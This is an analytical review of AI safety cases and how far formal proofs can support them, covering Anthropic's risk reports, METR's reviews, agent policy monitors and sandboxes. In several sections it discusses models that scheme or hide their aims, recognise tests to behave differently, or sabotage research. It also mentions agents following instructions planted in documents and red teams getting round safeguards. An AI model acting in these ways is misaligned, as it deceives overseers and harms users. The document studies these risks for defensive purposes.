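A test result barely changes confidence in a safety claim if people already believed the claim and expected the result. A second test adds the most when someone who knew the first result would still find the second surprising if the claim were false. Ten versions of the same test may therefore add less than two tests that work differently.

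To estimate the probabilities, Barrett and colleagues used a panel of 50 copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini, each assigned the role of an expert such as an economist or a policy analyst. The panel's estimates covered eight doubts about the cyber template. Seven were given a 62% to 73% chance of being justified, while the doubt that a model would scheme to resist fine-tuning was given only 19%. Ten repetitions produced similar numbers, but copies of one model share blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that the numbers are right.

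### Proofs in industrial standards

Established industries have standards that specify how much evidence is enough for a given level of risk. ISO 26262 does this for electronics in cars and DO-178C for software in aircraft. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace some tests with formal proofs. The proofs count towards certification alongside reviews, the remaining tests and records of how engineers developed the software.

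Neural networks fit these standards badly. DO-178C requires engineers to trace software back to its requirements, and no single weight in a network corresponds to a requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore developed guidance on what it calls learning assurance, which requires evidence about the training data, the training process and the network's robustness. In 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance*, a study of how proofs could supply part of that evidence. Its example was a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft component, which is also the task in Collins's benchmark for the verification competition.

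Fink, Adiego and colleagues report in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* that IEC 61511, the safety standard for process industries such as chemicals, does not consider neural networks in the systems that protect a plant. Three newer documents do address machine learning, and all recommend formal methods for high-risk systems: ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, ISO/IEC 24029 on the robustness of neural networks, and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469.

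They also recommend writing the specification in three steps. A safety engineer uses a risk analysis to set a general requirement, a control engineer turns it into a concrete limit, such as a maximum temperature, and a specialist in formal methods translates the limit into a formula. The three usually have to repeat these steps several times because their fields use different language.

It is unclear whether any regulator has accepted a proof about a neural network as evidence for a controller in service. The verification studies described so far report no such case. The ACAS Xu networks are prototypes, and the vancomycin controller learned from simulated patients. At CERN, researchers have verified properties of a network that controls a cooling tower, but Fink and colleagues describe applying the new standards as future work. There may be unpublicised approvals, since manufacturers often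 keep certification evidence confidential.

Advanced AI has no comparable standard to certify against. Feakins and colleagues list this among the main obstacles to safety cases in the field, because each company has to decide for itself what to show and how much evidence is enough.

### "The model cannot cause the harm"

In one of the founding papers on safety cases for AI, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) distinguish four kinds of argument: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy although it could cause one, and that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Later drafts have turned these into more specific claims.

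Inability is the simplest argument. In the cyber template, the evidence for it comes from tests. For example, one of the template's lowest-level claims is that the model scored no higher than "cybersecurity apprentice" level on a set of vulnerability-finding tasks. Once somebody has checked the result, that claim is practically certain.

The hard step is inferring the top claim from the score. The testers may not have got the best performance out of the model, and attackers may have data or tools that the testers lack. An average score can also hide one dangerous skill. The template lists doubts such as whether evaluators are under pressure to choose convenient tasks and whether the developer knows how other people have enhanced the model.

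An inability argument also holds only until models become capable enough to cause the harm in question. In early 2025, Barrett and colleagues thought such an argument might be adequate for the models of the time, but they expected more capable models to need stronger arguments.

### "Safeguards stop misuse"

If an AI system could help an attacker, the developer can argue that its safeguards make the help too hard to obtain. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring this with red teams, who try to get round the safeguards. The developer records how much effort they need and enters it into a model of how many real attackers would persist. For example, if evading the safeguards takes 50 hours of skilled work and one would-be attacker in ten would put in that much time, the safeguards would prevent 90% of attempts.

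The effort an attack takes can fall suddenly if someone publishes a working method, so in the sketch the developer keeps updating its estimate after release. The developer cannot recruit a representative sample of terrorists, so the share of attackers who would persist is harder to measure.

### "The model has no hidden aims"

An AI system is scheming if it pursues aims its developers did not intend and hides those aims, and perhaps its abilities, from them. *Towards Evaluations-Based Safety Cases for AI Scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) proposes several ways to argue that scheming will not lead to catastrophe. Developers could test whether the model has the abilities that scheming requires, or whether it could do serious harm by scheming. They could also add direct evidence that the model's aims match their own. According to the paper, nobody has yet confidently satisfied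 many of the assumptions behind these arguments.

Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a training technique, deliberative alignment, lowered the rate of scheming measured in tests from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that a developer could treat the remainder as a residual risk. That would be reasonable if the fault occurred at random, but a model that schemed well enough to recognise the tests would also score under 1%. The measured rate may therefore be weak evidence about the models that matter most.

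### "Behaviour in tests carries over to use"

A safety case that relies on tests must show that the results carry over to deployment, because a clean test record bounds the failure rate only for runs from the same distribution as the tests. A language model can often find clues in its input about whether it is being tested. If its behaviour depends on those clues, more tests of the same kind will not show how it behaves in deployment.

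*An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) tries to deal with the problem for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. During training, a second AI system points out flaws in the agent's answers, which is meant to make honesty the agent's best strategy. The safety case then needs four claims:

1. The agent has become good at this form of debate.
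2. An agent that is good at it is mostly honest.
3. The agent does not become much less honest in use.
4. The company can tolerate some errors.

Training continues during deployment to support the third claim. Under the fourth claim, the system does not have to behave perfectly, provided that no single error is catastrophic. The second claim is probably the hardest to support, because it requires both good scores and a theory of what the training does to the model.

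### "The total risk is below a threshold"

Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. The top claim of a safety case could therefore be that the probability of such an event stays below a stated figure. If a company identifies ten ways a catastrophe could happen and shows that each has a probability of at most 0.1%, the probability that any of the ten happens is at most 1%. That figure excludes any way that nobody thought of, so the case also needs a claim that the list is complete.

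Someone also has to choose the threshold for acceptable risk. Risk assessments usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity. Feakins and colleagues point out that if the harm is human extinction, the severity appears infinite and even a negligible probability seems unacceptable. British safety regulation avoids this by requiring companies to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Engineers can estimate that cost and benefit for a chemical plant, but people's estimates of both differ by orders of magnitude when the harm is extinction.

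### What safety engineers object to

Feakins, Habli and Morgan work at the University of York, which has long researched safety cases. They mainly object that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In other industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the tests before release are only one part of the evidence. Most draft safety cases for AI start from a finished model and argue that tests found nothing wrong with it.

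They also make narrower criticisms. The cyber template presents evidence for its claim about novel attacks but no argument connecting that evidence to the claim. Other papers propose turning safety cases into fixed standards, although safety cases are meant to be adapted to each system. It is also unclear who decides which harms count. Some definitions cover only catastrophes, so a flaw in a model's goals might count as a hazard only once the expected damage reaches billions of dollars.

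Some of these objections have answers. Clymer and colleagues deliberately limited their framework to deployment decisions, and said it could be adapted to training. Barrett and colleagues' seven-day argument provides the kind of reasoning that the claim about novel attacks lacked, though they do not consider their version strong.

The comparison with aircraft engines also has limits. Engineers can calculate how a thicker blade will respond to a bird strike, but developers can seldom predict how a change in training will affect a model's aims, so a record of careful decisions is weaker evidence for an AI system. Such a record is more useful when the link between a decision and its effect is clearer. For example, Feakins and colleagues suggest, among other steps, leaving material about weapons out of the training data. A safety case that starts with the finished model would not count this step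 as evidence.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a different criticism. He thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is meant to collect evidence about risks. They share the worry about documents that merely confirm a decision already made, which safety engineers call "paper safety".

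### Anthropic's risk reports

A series of reports by Anthropic is the closest thing to a safety case that an AI company has published. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) based its argument for the safety of later models on experience with earlier ones, the incentives in training and an assessment of the models' alignment.

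Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers February to July in 186 pages, and its argument rests on eight claims. Its rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

| Claim | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| 1 | The models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly |
| 2 | The misalignment that Anthropic knows about has a low expected harm |
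| 3 | Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely |
| 4 | Severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts, and that Anthropic has missed, has a low expected harm |
| 5 | Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4 |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from the kind in claim 3 |
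| 7 | The analysis of possible threats is sufficient |
| 8 | The risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned is low |

Claims 2, 3, 4 and 8 divide misalignment into types, and claim 7 covers the possibility that the analysis has left something out. The claims use words such as "unlikely" where a proof would have a formula, so it is hard to say what observation would show a claim to be false.

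Four arguments support Claim 3, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the training these models received, and the alignment assessment. Anthropic rates the problem as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each of these grounds and "very unlikely" overall.

That is sound if the arguments are independent. For example, suppose the odds of such misalignment started at 1 to 4 and each of the four arguments cut them to a third. The odds would fall to 1 to 324, a probability of about 0.3%. But the arguments may share a weakness. If both earlier and current models could hide misalignment from every test, the four arguments together might lower the odds little more than one would, to about 1 to 12, or 8%. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem, saying that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that relevant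 abilities may change suddenly as models grow.

In the August report, Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap, unnoticed at the time, in the classifiers that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons, and raised its earlier risk rating for known weapons of these kinds. A safety case that relied on those classifiers would have been wrong for most of a year. This supports the York researchers' view that the work has to continue after release.

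### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates risks from AI, has reviewed several of these reports. In March, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. In May, METR (2026) was more critical, judging that the February report's section on AI that automates research did not adequately support its conclusion.

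Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published their review of the August claims about misalignment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on October 20. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

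On this reading, the conclusion depends mostly on claim 1, which is an inability claim. Each more capable model will weaken that claim, so the other claims will have to support more of the conclusion.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for its next reviews, which covered AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Tests are less useful here than they once were, because the models now score near the top of Anthropic's best task-based evaluations.

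Giving reviewers more access did not give outside readers more evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but outside readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. They cannot repeat METR's check the way they can repeat the check of a counterexample to a property of a neural network.

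In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that checking safety cases is the right priority now. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for ways to test them, and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Other companies could then try to replicate a safety measure on their own models, and outsiders could judge whether the investigators had done their job well. Shared standards would come later, once people agreed on how large the risk is and which measures reduce it.

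## Which safety-case claims could existing proofs support?

A proof can support a safety-case claim only if someone can write the claim, or part of it, as a formula about a mathematical model. The formula has to capture what people mean by the claim, and the model has to include whatever in the surroundings affects the outcome. The table applies both tests to the five claims about advanced AI from the previous section and to two that proofs support better, one about a car and one about an AI agent's actions.

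| Claim | Does a formula exist? | Does an adequate model of the surroundings exist? | Nearest property proved, and for what system | What other evidence would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This car keeps a safe distance | Yes | Partly: equations for two cars on a straight road | The gap stays large enough for 5 seconds; network with five layers of 20 units | That sensors, drivers, roads and computers match the model |
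| The agent takes only permitted actions | Yes, if each action has a fixed form, such as a payment | Yes for the software, no for its effects on the world | Programs cannot change each other's data without permission; 10,000 lines of operating-system code | That the permissions rule out the harm |
| The model cannot cause the harm | No | No | Minimum accuracy at picking the largest of four numbers; 8,320 parameters | That tests brought out the model's full abilities |
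| Safeguards stop misuse | Only for parts, such as "a filter checks every output" | No | A classifier gives one answer throughout a box around a sentence's variants; 4,000 parameters | That the filter is right, and how many attackers persist |
| The model has no hidden aims | No | No | None | Everything |
| Behaviour in tests carries over to use | Partly | No | Small changes to one input leave the answer the same; up to 138 million parameters, in narrow cases | That the tests resemble real use |
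| The total risk is below a threshold | Yes, but with undefined terms | No | A pendulum swings up with a probability of at least 0.95 | That the list of dangers is complete and each estimate is sound |

### A car that keeps a safe distance

Cruise control is about as favourable a case as proofs can have. Instruments measure the gap and the speeds, the equations are short, and four tools agree on the result. Suppose a manufacturer put the competition's proof into a safety case. The argument would run as follows:

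1. A distance is safe if it is at least 10 + 1.4v metres, where v is the following car's speed.
2. In the model, the gap stays at or above that distance for five seconds, from every starting state in the stated ranges.
3. The real car on a real road behaves like the model.
4. Therefore this car keeps a safe distance.

The tools proved step 2. Step 3 rests on at least five assumptions, and the proof says nothing about whether they are true.

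The first is that the sensors are accurate, because the benchmark gives the network the exact gap and speeds. In the earlier example, a car closes on another at 10 metres per second and needs 10 metres to match its speed. If it starts to brake when its radar shows 10 metres but the true gap is 8, it hits the other car at a relative speed of about 4.5 metres per second.

The proof also assumes that the driver in front brakes at about 2 metres per second squared. A real driver can brake about four times as hard, and another car can cut in. The unlimited-time proof by Teuber and colleagues does not cover these cases either, because it assumes the front car keeps a constant speed.

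Tyres and brakes are a third source of doubt. In the benchmark's equation, the car's acceleration approaches whatever the controller commands, however strong, on any surface. If a wet road reduced the deceleration in the radar example from 5 to 3 metres per second squared, the car would need almost 17 metres to brake instead of 10.

The car's computer must also run the verified network, with the same weights and close to the same rounding, and must act every 0.1 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 5 metres if the computer freezes for half a second. Teuber and colleagues similarly assume that the controller acts at least once in every interval of a fixed length.

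Finally, the car has to stay within the conditions the proof covers. The proof covers only starting gaps of 79 metres or more, so it doesn't apply to a car that has settled at the required gap of about 52 metres. A different starting speed can also change the result. *NNV* (2020) describes tests of a cruise-control network of the same size, with a lead car that braked harder, at 5 metres per second squared. When the lead car started at 24 to 25 metres per second, the gap fell below the required distance. The network also performed worse on a nonlinear model of the car than on the linear model used to train it.

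The proof is still useful, because it replaces one vague question with several that engineers can investigate separately. They can measure radar errors, test the brakes on wet roads and switch the system off outside the verified range. Other drivers are harder to deal with, because a manufacturer that restricts cruise control to dry motorways still can't control how hard other people brake. Barrett and colleagues suggest a separate category, contextual doubt, for uncertainty about surroundings that the developer cannot control.

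### How the doubts add up

Harm can happen in two ways: either some assumption fails, or all of them hold and harm happens anyway. Therefore

P(harm) ≤ P(some assumption fails) + P(harm if all assumptions hold)

A proof that covers every case makes the second term zero. The first term is at most the sum of the doubts about each assumption, as in the seven-day argument. So if five assumptions each have a 1% chance of being false, the chance of harm could be as high as 5%, even with a perfect proof. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, close to the 5% sum.

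Only better evidence about the assumptions can reduce this figure, because the second term, which depends on the verifier, is already zero. To bring the figure down to one in a million, the doubts about those assumptions would have to average one in five million.

The limit can be far above the true risk, since a failed assumption does not always cause a crash. The benchmark car starts with at least 26 metres to spare, so a two-metre radar error would probably do no harm. If only one failure in ten led to a crash, the limit would fall from 5% to 0.5%. But the manufacturer would need evidence for that ratio, which the proof cannot provide.

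A probabilistic proof leaves some chance of failure even when all its assumptions hold. The pendulum proven to swing up with a probability of at least 0.95 could still fail up to 5% of the time. If five assumptions each had a 1% chance of being false, that limit would rise to 10%.

### Claims about the model itself

The same calculation would apply to an advanced AI model if someone could write down the statement to be proved, but nobody can yet do this for most of the claims in the table.

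An inability claim requires an upper limit on what a model can do, whatever prompt it receives and however an attacker retrains it or equips it with tools. The closest existing proofs instead give a lower limit on how well a model picks the largest of four numbers. That task also has an exact right answer. No equally exact definition of "finding a serious software vulnerability" covers all software, so developers have to rely on tests.

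Hidden aims are harder to express as a formula. A specification for a network can refer to its inputs, its outputs and the numbers inside it, but researchers have no accepted way to define an aim in those terms. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 AI researchers, company staff and officials, notes that nobody can inspect a system's goals directly and leaves "concrete definitions and measures of goals" to future work. Researchers could still prove that a model never takes a particular action in a particular simulation, but a model with hidden aims might pass that check as easily as one without them.

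Part of the claim that test behaviour carries over to real use can be written formally. The specification is that the model acts the same way on two inputs that describe the same task and differ only in a clue, such as a file name that contains the word "test". This compares two runs of one network, as the monotonicity checks on the aircraft networks do. For a single task and a single clue, running the model twice is enough, without a proof, if its output involves no randomness. But a safety case needs the result for every task and every clue, and no one has a list of the clues that a model might notice. Existing robustness proofs cover only small numerical changes around one input, which is a much simpler set of inputs.

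No probability model supports the claim about total risk, although it looks the most mathematical because "the probability of a catastrophe is at most 1%" is already an inequality. The pendulum proof works because the researchers chose a distribution for the disturbances, but there is no comparable distribution for attackers' plans or a new AI model's behaviour. Barrett and colleagues describe a choice between a strong claim, such as "no cyber risk", in which confidence may be low, and a weaker claim about the probability of a stated amount of damage, in which confidence may be higher. The weaker claim is more honest, but the probability it states still needs evidence.

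### A model that must not help build a weapon

The steps used for the car also apply to the claim "This model will not help a user build a weapon." A guarantee about a closed loop has five parts, and the table lists them for both claims.

| Part of the guarantee | Cruise control | Weapon claim |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The network's weights | The model's weights and the rule for choosing each word |
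| Initial set | Ranges of positions and speeds | Every opening message up to some length |
| Plant | Equations of motion for two cars | The user, with their knowledge, skill and equipment |
| Horizon | 5 seconds | Until the user succeeds or gives up |
| Specification | The gap is at least 10 + 1.4v metres | The model's answers do not help: no formula |

Neither the controller nor the initial set is a problem at this stage. The weights define the controller exactly, and the initial set is finite and precisely defined, although it is far too large to check message by message.

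The plant is a more serious problem, because no equation describes what a person will do with an answer. We could try to avoid this problem by considering only the model's text and requiring that no answer be helpful to a weapon builder, whoever reads it. The claim would then be an open-loop property, which involves neither the plant nor a time horizon.

The formal statement still lacks the specification a verifier needs, which is a rule that labels any text "helps" or "does not help". Whether an answer helps depends on what the user could have done without it, so the same fact from a chemistry textbook may be useless to one person but supply what another lacked. A user can also spread a project over many conversations, each harmless by itself.

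A list of forbidden words would supply a formula, but it would block a history student and miss a paraphrase. A learned classifier is a better substitute. The specification then becomes:

for every answer that reaches the user, the classifier's score is below the threshold.

This is a formal statement, and a short program can make it true by withholding every answer that scores too high. Researchers could prove that program correct for a model of any size, but the proof would show only that the classifier approved every released answer. They would still have to test the classifier to learn whether those answers are harmless, which was the original question.

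The safeguards claim in the first table therefore splits into two. A proof could support the claim that the filter checks every output, but not the claim that it recognises dangerous help. Feakins and colleagues sketch how a developer might argue the second claim by other means. The model's ability to give dangerous help comes from the training data, which is too large to clean completely, so the developer also trains the model to refuse. That training is imperfect, so the developer adds further safeguards, and somebody with the authority to do so accepts the remaining risk. Each measure can reduce the risk, but the sketch includes no proof that the risk stays below any limit.

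### Access control around an agent

Proofs are more useful when the danger comes from what a model does through other software. An AI agent acts by sending requests, called tool calls, to programs that make payments, delete files or send messages. A payment has an amount and a recipient, so a rule about payments can be written as a formula. Like the shield on the water tank, a small program can check each request against the rule before it is carried out, whatever the model's size.

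Such checks are needed because models do not reliably follow the rules they are given. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) reports tests of three models given explicit lists of permitted tools. Even the strongest instructions left up to 37% of adversarial attempts unblocked. A program outside the model reduced unauthorised calls to zero, assuming nobody had tampered with the tool registry or the system that issues credentials.

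Companies already sell this kind of control. In *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), Amazon Web Services announces a service that intercepts an agent's requests and checks them against policies written in a language called Cedar. Amazon says the approach can scale only if the policies are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour.

Cedar's developers wrote a mathematical model of the language in the proof assistant Lean, but the program that customers use is written in Rust. A proof about the Lean model applies to the Rust program only if the two behave the same way, so the developers compared them with automated tests. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) reports that the two calculated the size of a piece of text differently. In another case, the Lean model mistakenly rejected a valid form of internet address.

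*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) reduces this gap by running the Lean code itself. Its monitor checks each call with functions whose properties have been proved. In the paper's main example, an agent must send the public parts of a private report to Alice, once, at the address in a company directory. The monitor tracks where the text and the address came from, and refuses a second attempt even if the first one failed. The proofs still rely on the Python code that passes requests to the monitor, and on tools behaving as declared. If an attacker changes the directory, the monitor will approve a message to the wrong address, because that address still comes from the directory.

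Writing the policy is a separate problem, and it is hard even for short policies. The following example adapts one from Shivakumar and colleagues, with payments in place of deletions. An agent may pay Ann once and Bob once. The monitor searches its permissions in order, and the first covers Bob while the second covers Ann. Someone widens the first permission to cover either person. If the agent then pays Ann, that uses up the first permission, so it can pay Ann again but cannot pay Bob. The monitor has followed its rules exactly, but the result is both less useful and less safe. Shivakumar and colleagues built a checker that detects when a change would break legitimate work. Out of 51 test changes, it approved all 21 harmless ones and none of the other 30. The checker does not test for safety. For example, it would approve a change that lets an agent send Alice the public parts of a report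 twice, even if the task allows only one message.

### Turning written policies into rules

Most organisations write their policies in ordinary language, so somebody has to translate them into formal rules. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to do this and measured how often it went wrong. One policy required authenticating the customer before any action. The resulting rule blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the tools that perform authentication, so no customer could ever be authenticated. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed rules for the airline and 13% for a shop.

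Among calls that changed something, the surviving rules reduced the share that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline agent and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. In a banking test, attackers planted instructions in documents that the agent read. No payment reached an attacker's account in 288 trials, but in 8 the agent followed planted instructions to pay someone the customer had paid before, which the policy allows.

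These figures come from tests, and the checks on the rules are much simpler than a proof. The figures show how much can go wrong when a written policy is translated into a formula, before any proof begins. Yu and colleagues also exclude policies about what a model may say, a category that includes the weapon claim.

### Sandboxes and the systems below them

A sandbox confines a program so that it cannot reach other programs or their data. Developers can run an agent's code in one, but the sandbox is only as secure as the operating system that enforces it. The best-known verified example is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. Its developers have proved that its C code does what its specification says. For some configurations, they have also proved that one program cannot read or change another's data without permission.

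The record since then is strong evidence that such proofs work. The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional error in the 10,000 verified lines since the proof was completed in 2009. Over the same period, people have found small defects in every class of unverified kernel code, such as the startup code.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains outside the proof: about 340 lines of assembly code on one type of processor, some 1,200 lines of start-up code, the hardware itself, and any device that can write to memory directly. The proof that secrets stay secret does not cover timing, so a program might still learn something from how long an operation takes. The guarantees also depend on how people set the system up. If an administrator gives an agent's sandbox permission to write to another program's memory, the kernel will allow it, as specified.

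Large companies have begun to use similar proofs. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a verified component that keeps customers' virtual machines apart on Amazon's newest servers. The proofs cover the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and they rely on the hardware and the Rust compiler being correct. Amazon plans to extend the proofs to other components.

These systems would support the claim that an agent takes only permitted actions. The arithmetic is the same as for the car: the proof removes most of the doubt about the code it covers, but doubts remain about the hardware, the settings, the tools and the policy. The doubt about the policy is the greatest, because an agent that is allowed to send email can still send a harmful one.

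### What experts have concluded

The *Singapore Consensus* makes a similar distinction. It describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", and names as targets the code that AI systems write, the software around a model, and the measures used to contain a model. But it concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as researchers who design AI systems with safety guarantees in mind, so this judgement does not come only from sceptics.

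The assessments from 2026 are no more optimistic than that one from 2025. Sasaki and colleagues, who develop verification tools, write that the methods do not yet work on the very large networks used in many real applications. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to be hard to apply to general-purpose networks, and point to long-standing doubts about whether the methods are practical for much more modest software. The seL4 record is good evidence against those doubts when programmers write a small program to match a precise specification, but a language model is produced by training on text and has no such specification.

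## Which gaps would better tools close, and which look structural?

Existing proofs support only small parts of a safety case for an advanced AI system. We can treat a gap as an engineering problem if it would disappear once we had a program that could instantly prove or refute any mathematical statement. Other gaps would remain, because someone would still have to supply the statement and the model of the world it refers to. Those gaps are structural for formal verification, as are any that provably no tool can close.

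### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way to extend proofs to advanced AI. The 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, one of the creators of Reluplex. Their proposal has three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
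- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The pendulum proofs already have this structure, with the equation of motion as the world model and the limit on the angle as the specification. The guarantee can be a proof that covers every case, a proved upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that bound that approaches the right value as computation increases.

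The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier can check its outputs instead of its weights. For example, the system might propose a schedule for a power grid and supply a proof that no line exceeds its rating. A small program, the gatekeeper, would check the proof and put the schedule into effect only if the proof was valid.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous system. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of structures later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports mathematical models more than it supports proofs, since bridge engineers also rely on measured strengths and generous safety margins.

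The paper ranks world models from level 0 (no world model) to level 5. Trained simulators that nobody can inspect are at level 1, and the image generators in the taxiing and braking proofs belong there. Models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3. The paper also ranks specifications, from level 0 to level 7. Hand-written rules for narrow properties, such as a minimum gap between cars, are at level 3, and a level 7 specification would encode everything people want in every situation.

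### How much of the difficulty was proof search?

The argument that computation is a lasting barrier starts from the facts that deciding properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete and that halving the range of each of n variables produces 2ⁿ pieces. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools.

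Verifiers have improved much faster than the worst case would suggest. α,β-CROWN takes seconds to prove an aircraft property that took Reluplex almost three hours. Developers can also choose or train networks that are easier to verify, although this can reduce accuracy, as it did in the braking study.

Growth with dimension often comes from the method, not the problem. Take 100 copies of the one-variable plant from the discussion of Lyapunov functions, each with its own controller that reduces the state to at most 0.6 of its size. Suppose each copy also picks up 10% of the state of each of two neighbours. Halving every range would give 2¹⁰⁰ pieces, or about 10³⁰. But if m is the size of the largest state, the size of every next state is at most

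0.6m + 0.1m + 0.1m = 0.8m

so all 100 states shrink towards zero. This proof needs only one bound for each controller. The difficult part is finding the argument, and AI systems have become very good at finding arguments.

A proof can be hard to find but easy to check. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Nora Ammann's plan for a British research programme, relies on this difference. AI systems would search for certificates, such as Lyapunov functions, and a small trusted program would check them.

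This approach is limited because some true properties may have no short proof. If every true property of a ReLU network had one, every unsolvable 3-SAT problem would have a short proof that it is unsolvable, which few complexity theorists expect. Nobody knows whether the properties that matter for large trained networks have short proofs. Even for the tiny transformers that pick the largest of four numbers, the shortest proofs guaranteed much less accuracy than the networks achieved.

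The past year's results in mathematics show what AI systems can do when the statement to prove is clear. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's October 2026 release of AI-written papers on 372 open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The following month, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) notes that no AI result with a Lean certificate has needed a retraction, while several without one have.

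The Unique Games result is a hardness theorem. It implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation is NP-hard. Better provers can prove such hardness but cannot remove it. Whether P equals NP remains open.

These mathematical problems came with precise statements, which most safety claims lack. One of the October papers proves, in 199 pages, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where mathematicians could not previously rule them out. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses a definition of the zeta function already in Lean's public library. No library contains a definition of harm that a safety claim could use in the same way.

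Even in mathematics, a valid proof may prove the wrong statement. About 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean certificate, but when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) noted that nobody had yet systematically run the tests that AI-written Lean code needs.

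Missing definitions are a practical obstacle too. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tested AI models on 341 theorems to prove in Lean, with the informal proofs supplied. Success depended less on the area of mathematics than on whether a model could build the definitions and intermediate results that Lean's library lacked. This obstacle is shrinking for physical systems. *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) describes formalising a well-known theorem about fluid flow in roughly 48 hours and 414,000 lines of code.

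Proof search was a large part of the difficulty in verifying controllers for pendulums and drones, and better tools will probably keep reducing that difficulty. It was a much smaller part for the claims about advanced AI, because none of the five claims compared earlier has a complete formula for a prover to check.

### Physics, biology and people

In a 2024 essay, Andrew Dickson argued that formal verification will not give strong guarantees about advanced AI in the near term, mainly because nobody can model the relevant parts of the world. He begins with the difference between mathematical symbols and physical things. The reply *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, also by Ammann, quotes Dickson's example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers verified that its software would run as designed but did not prove that the lander would land safely or that its transistors would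 work.

Dickson also argues that the worst dangers involve biology and human behaviour, which have no complete set of equations. Predicting exactly how a new virus would affect a person would require simulating the virus and the body together, perhaps for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

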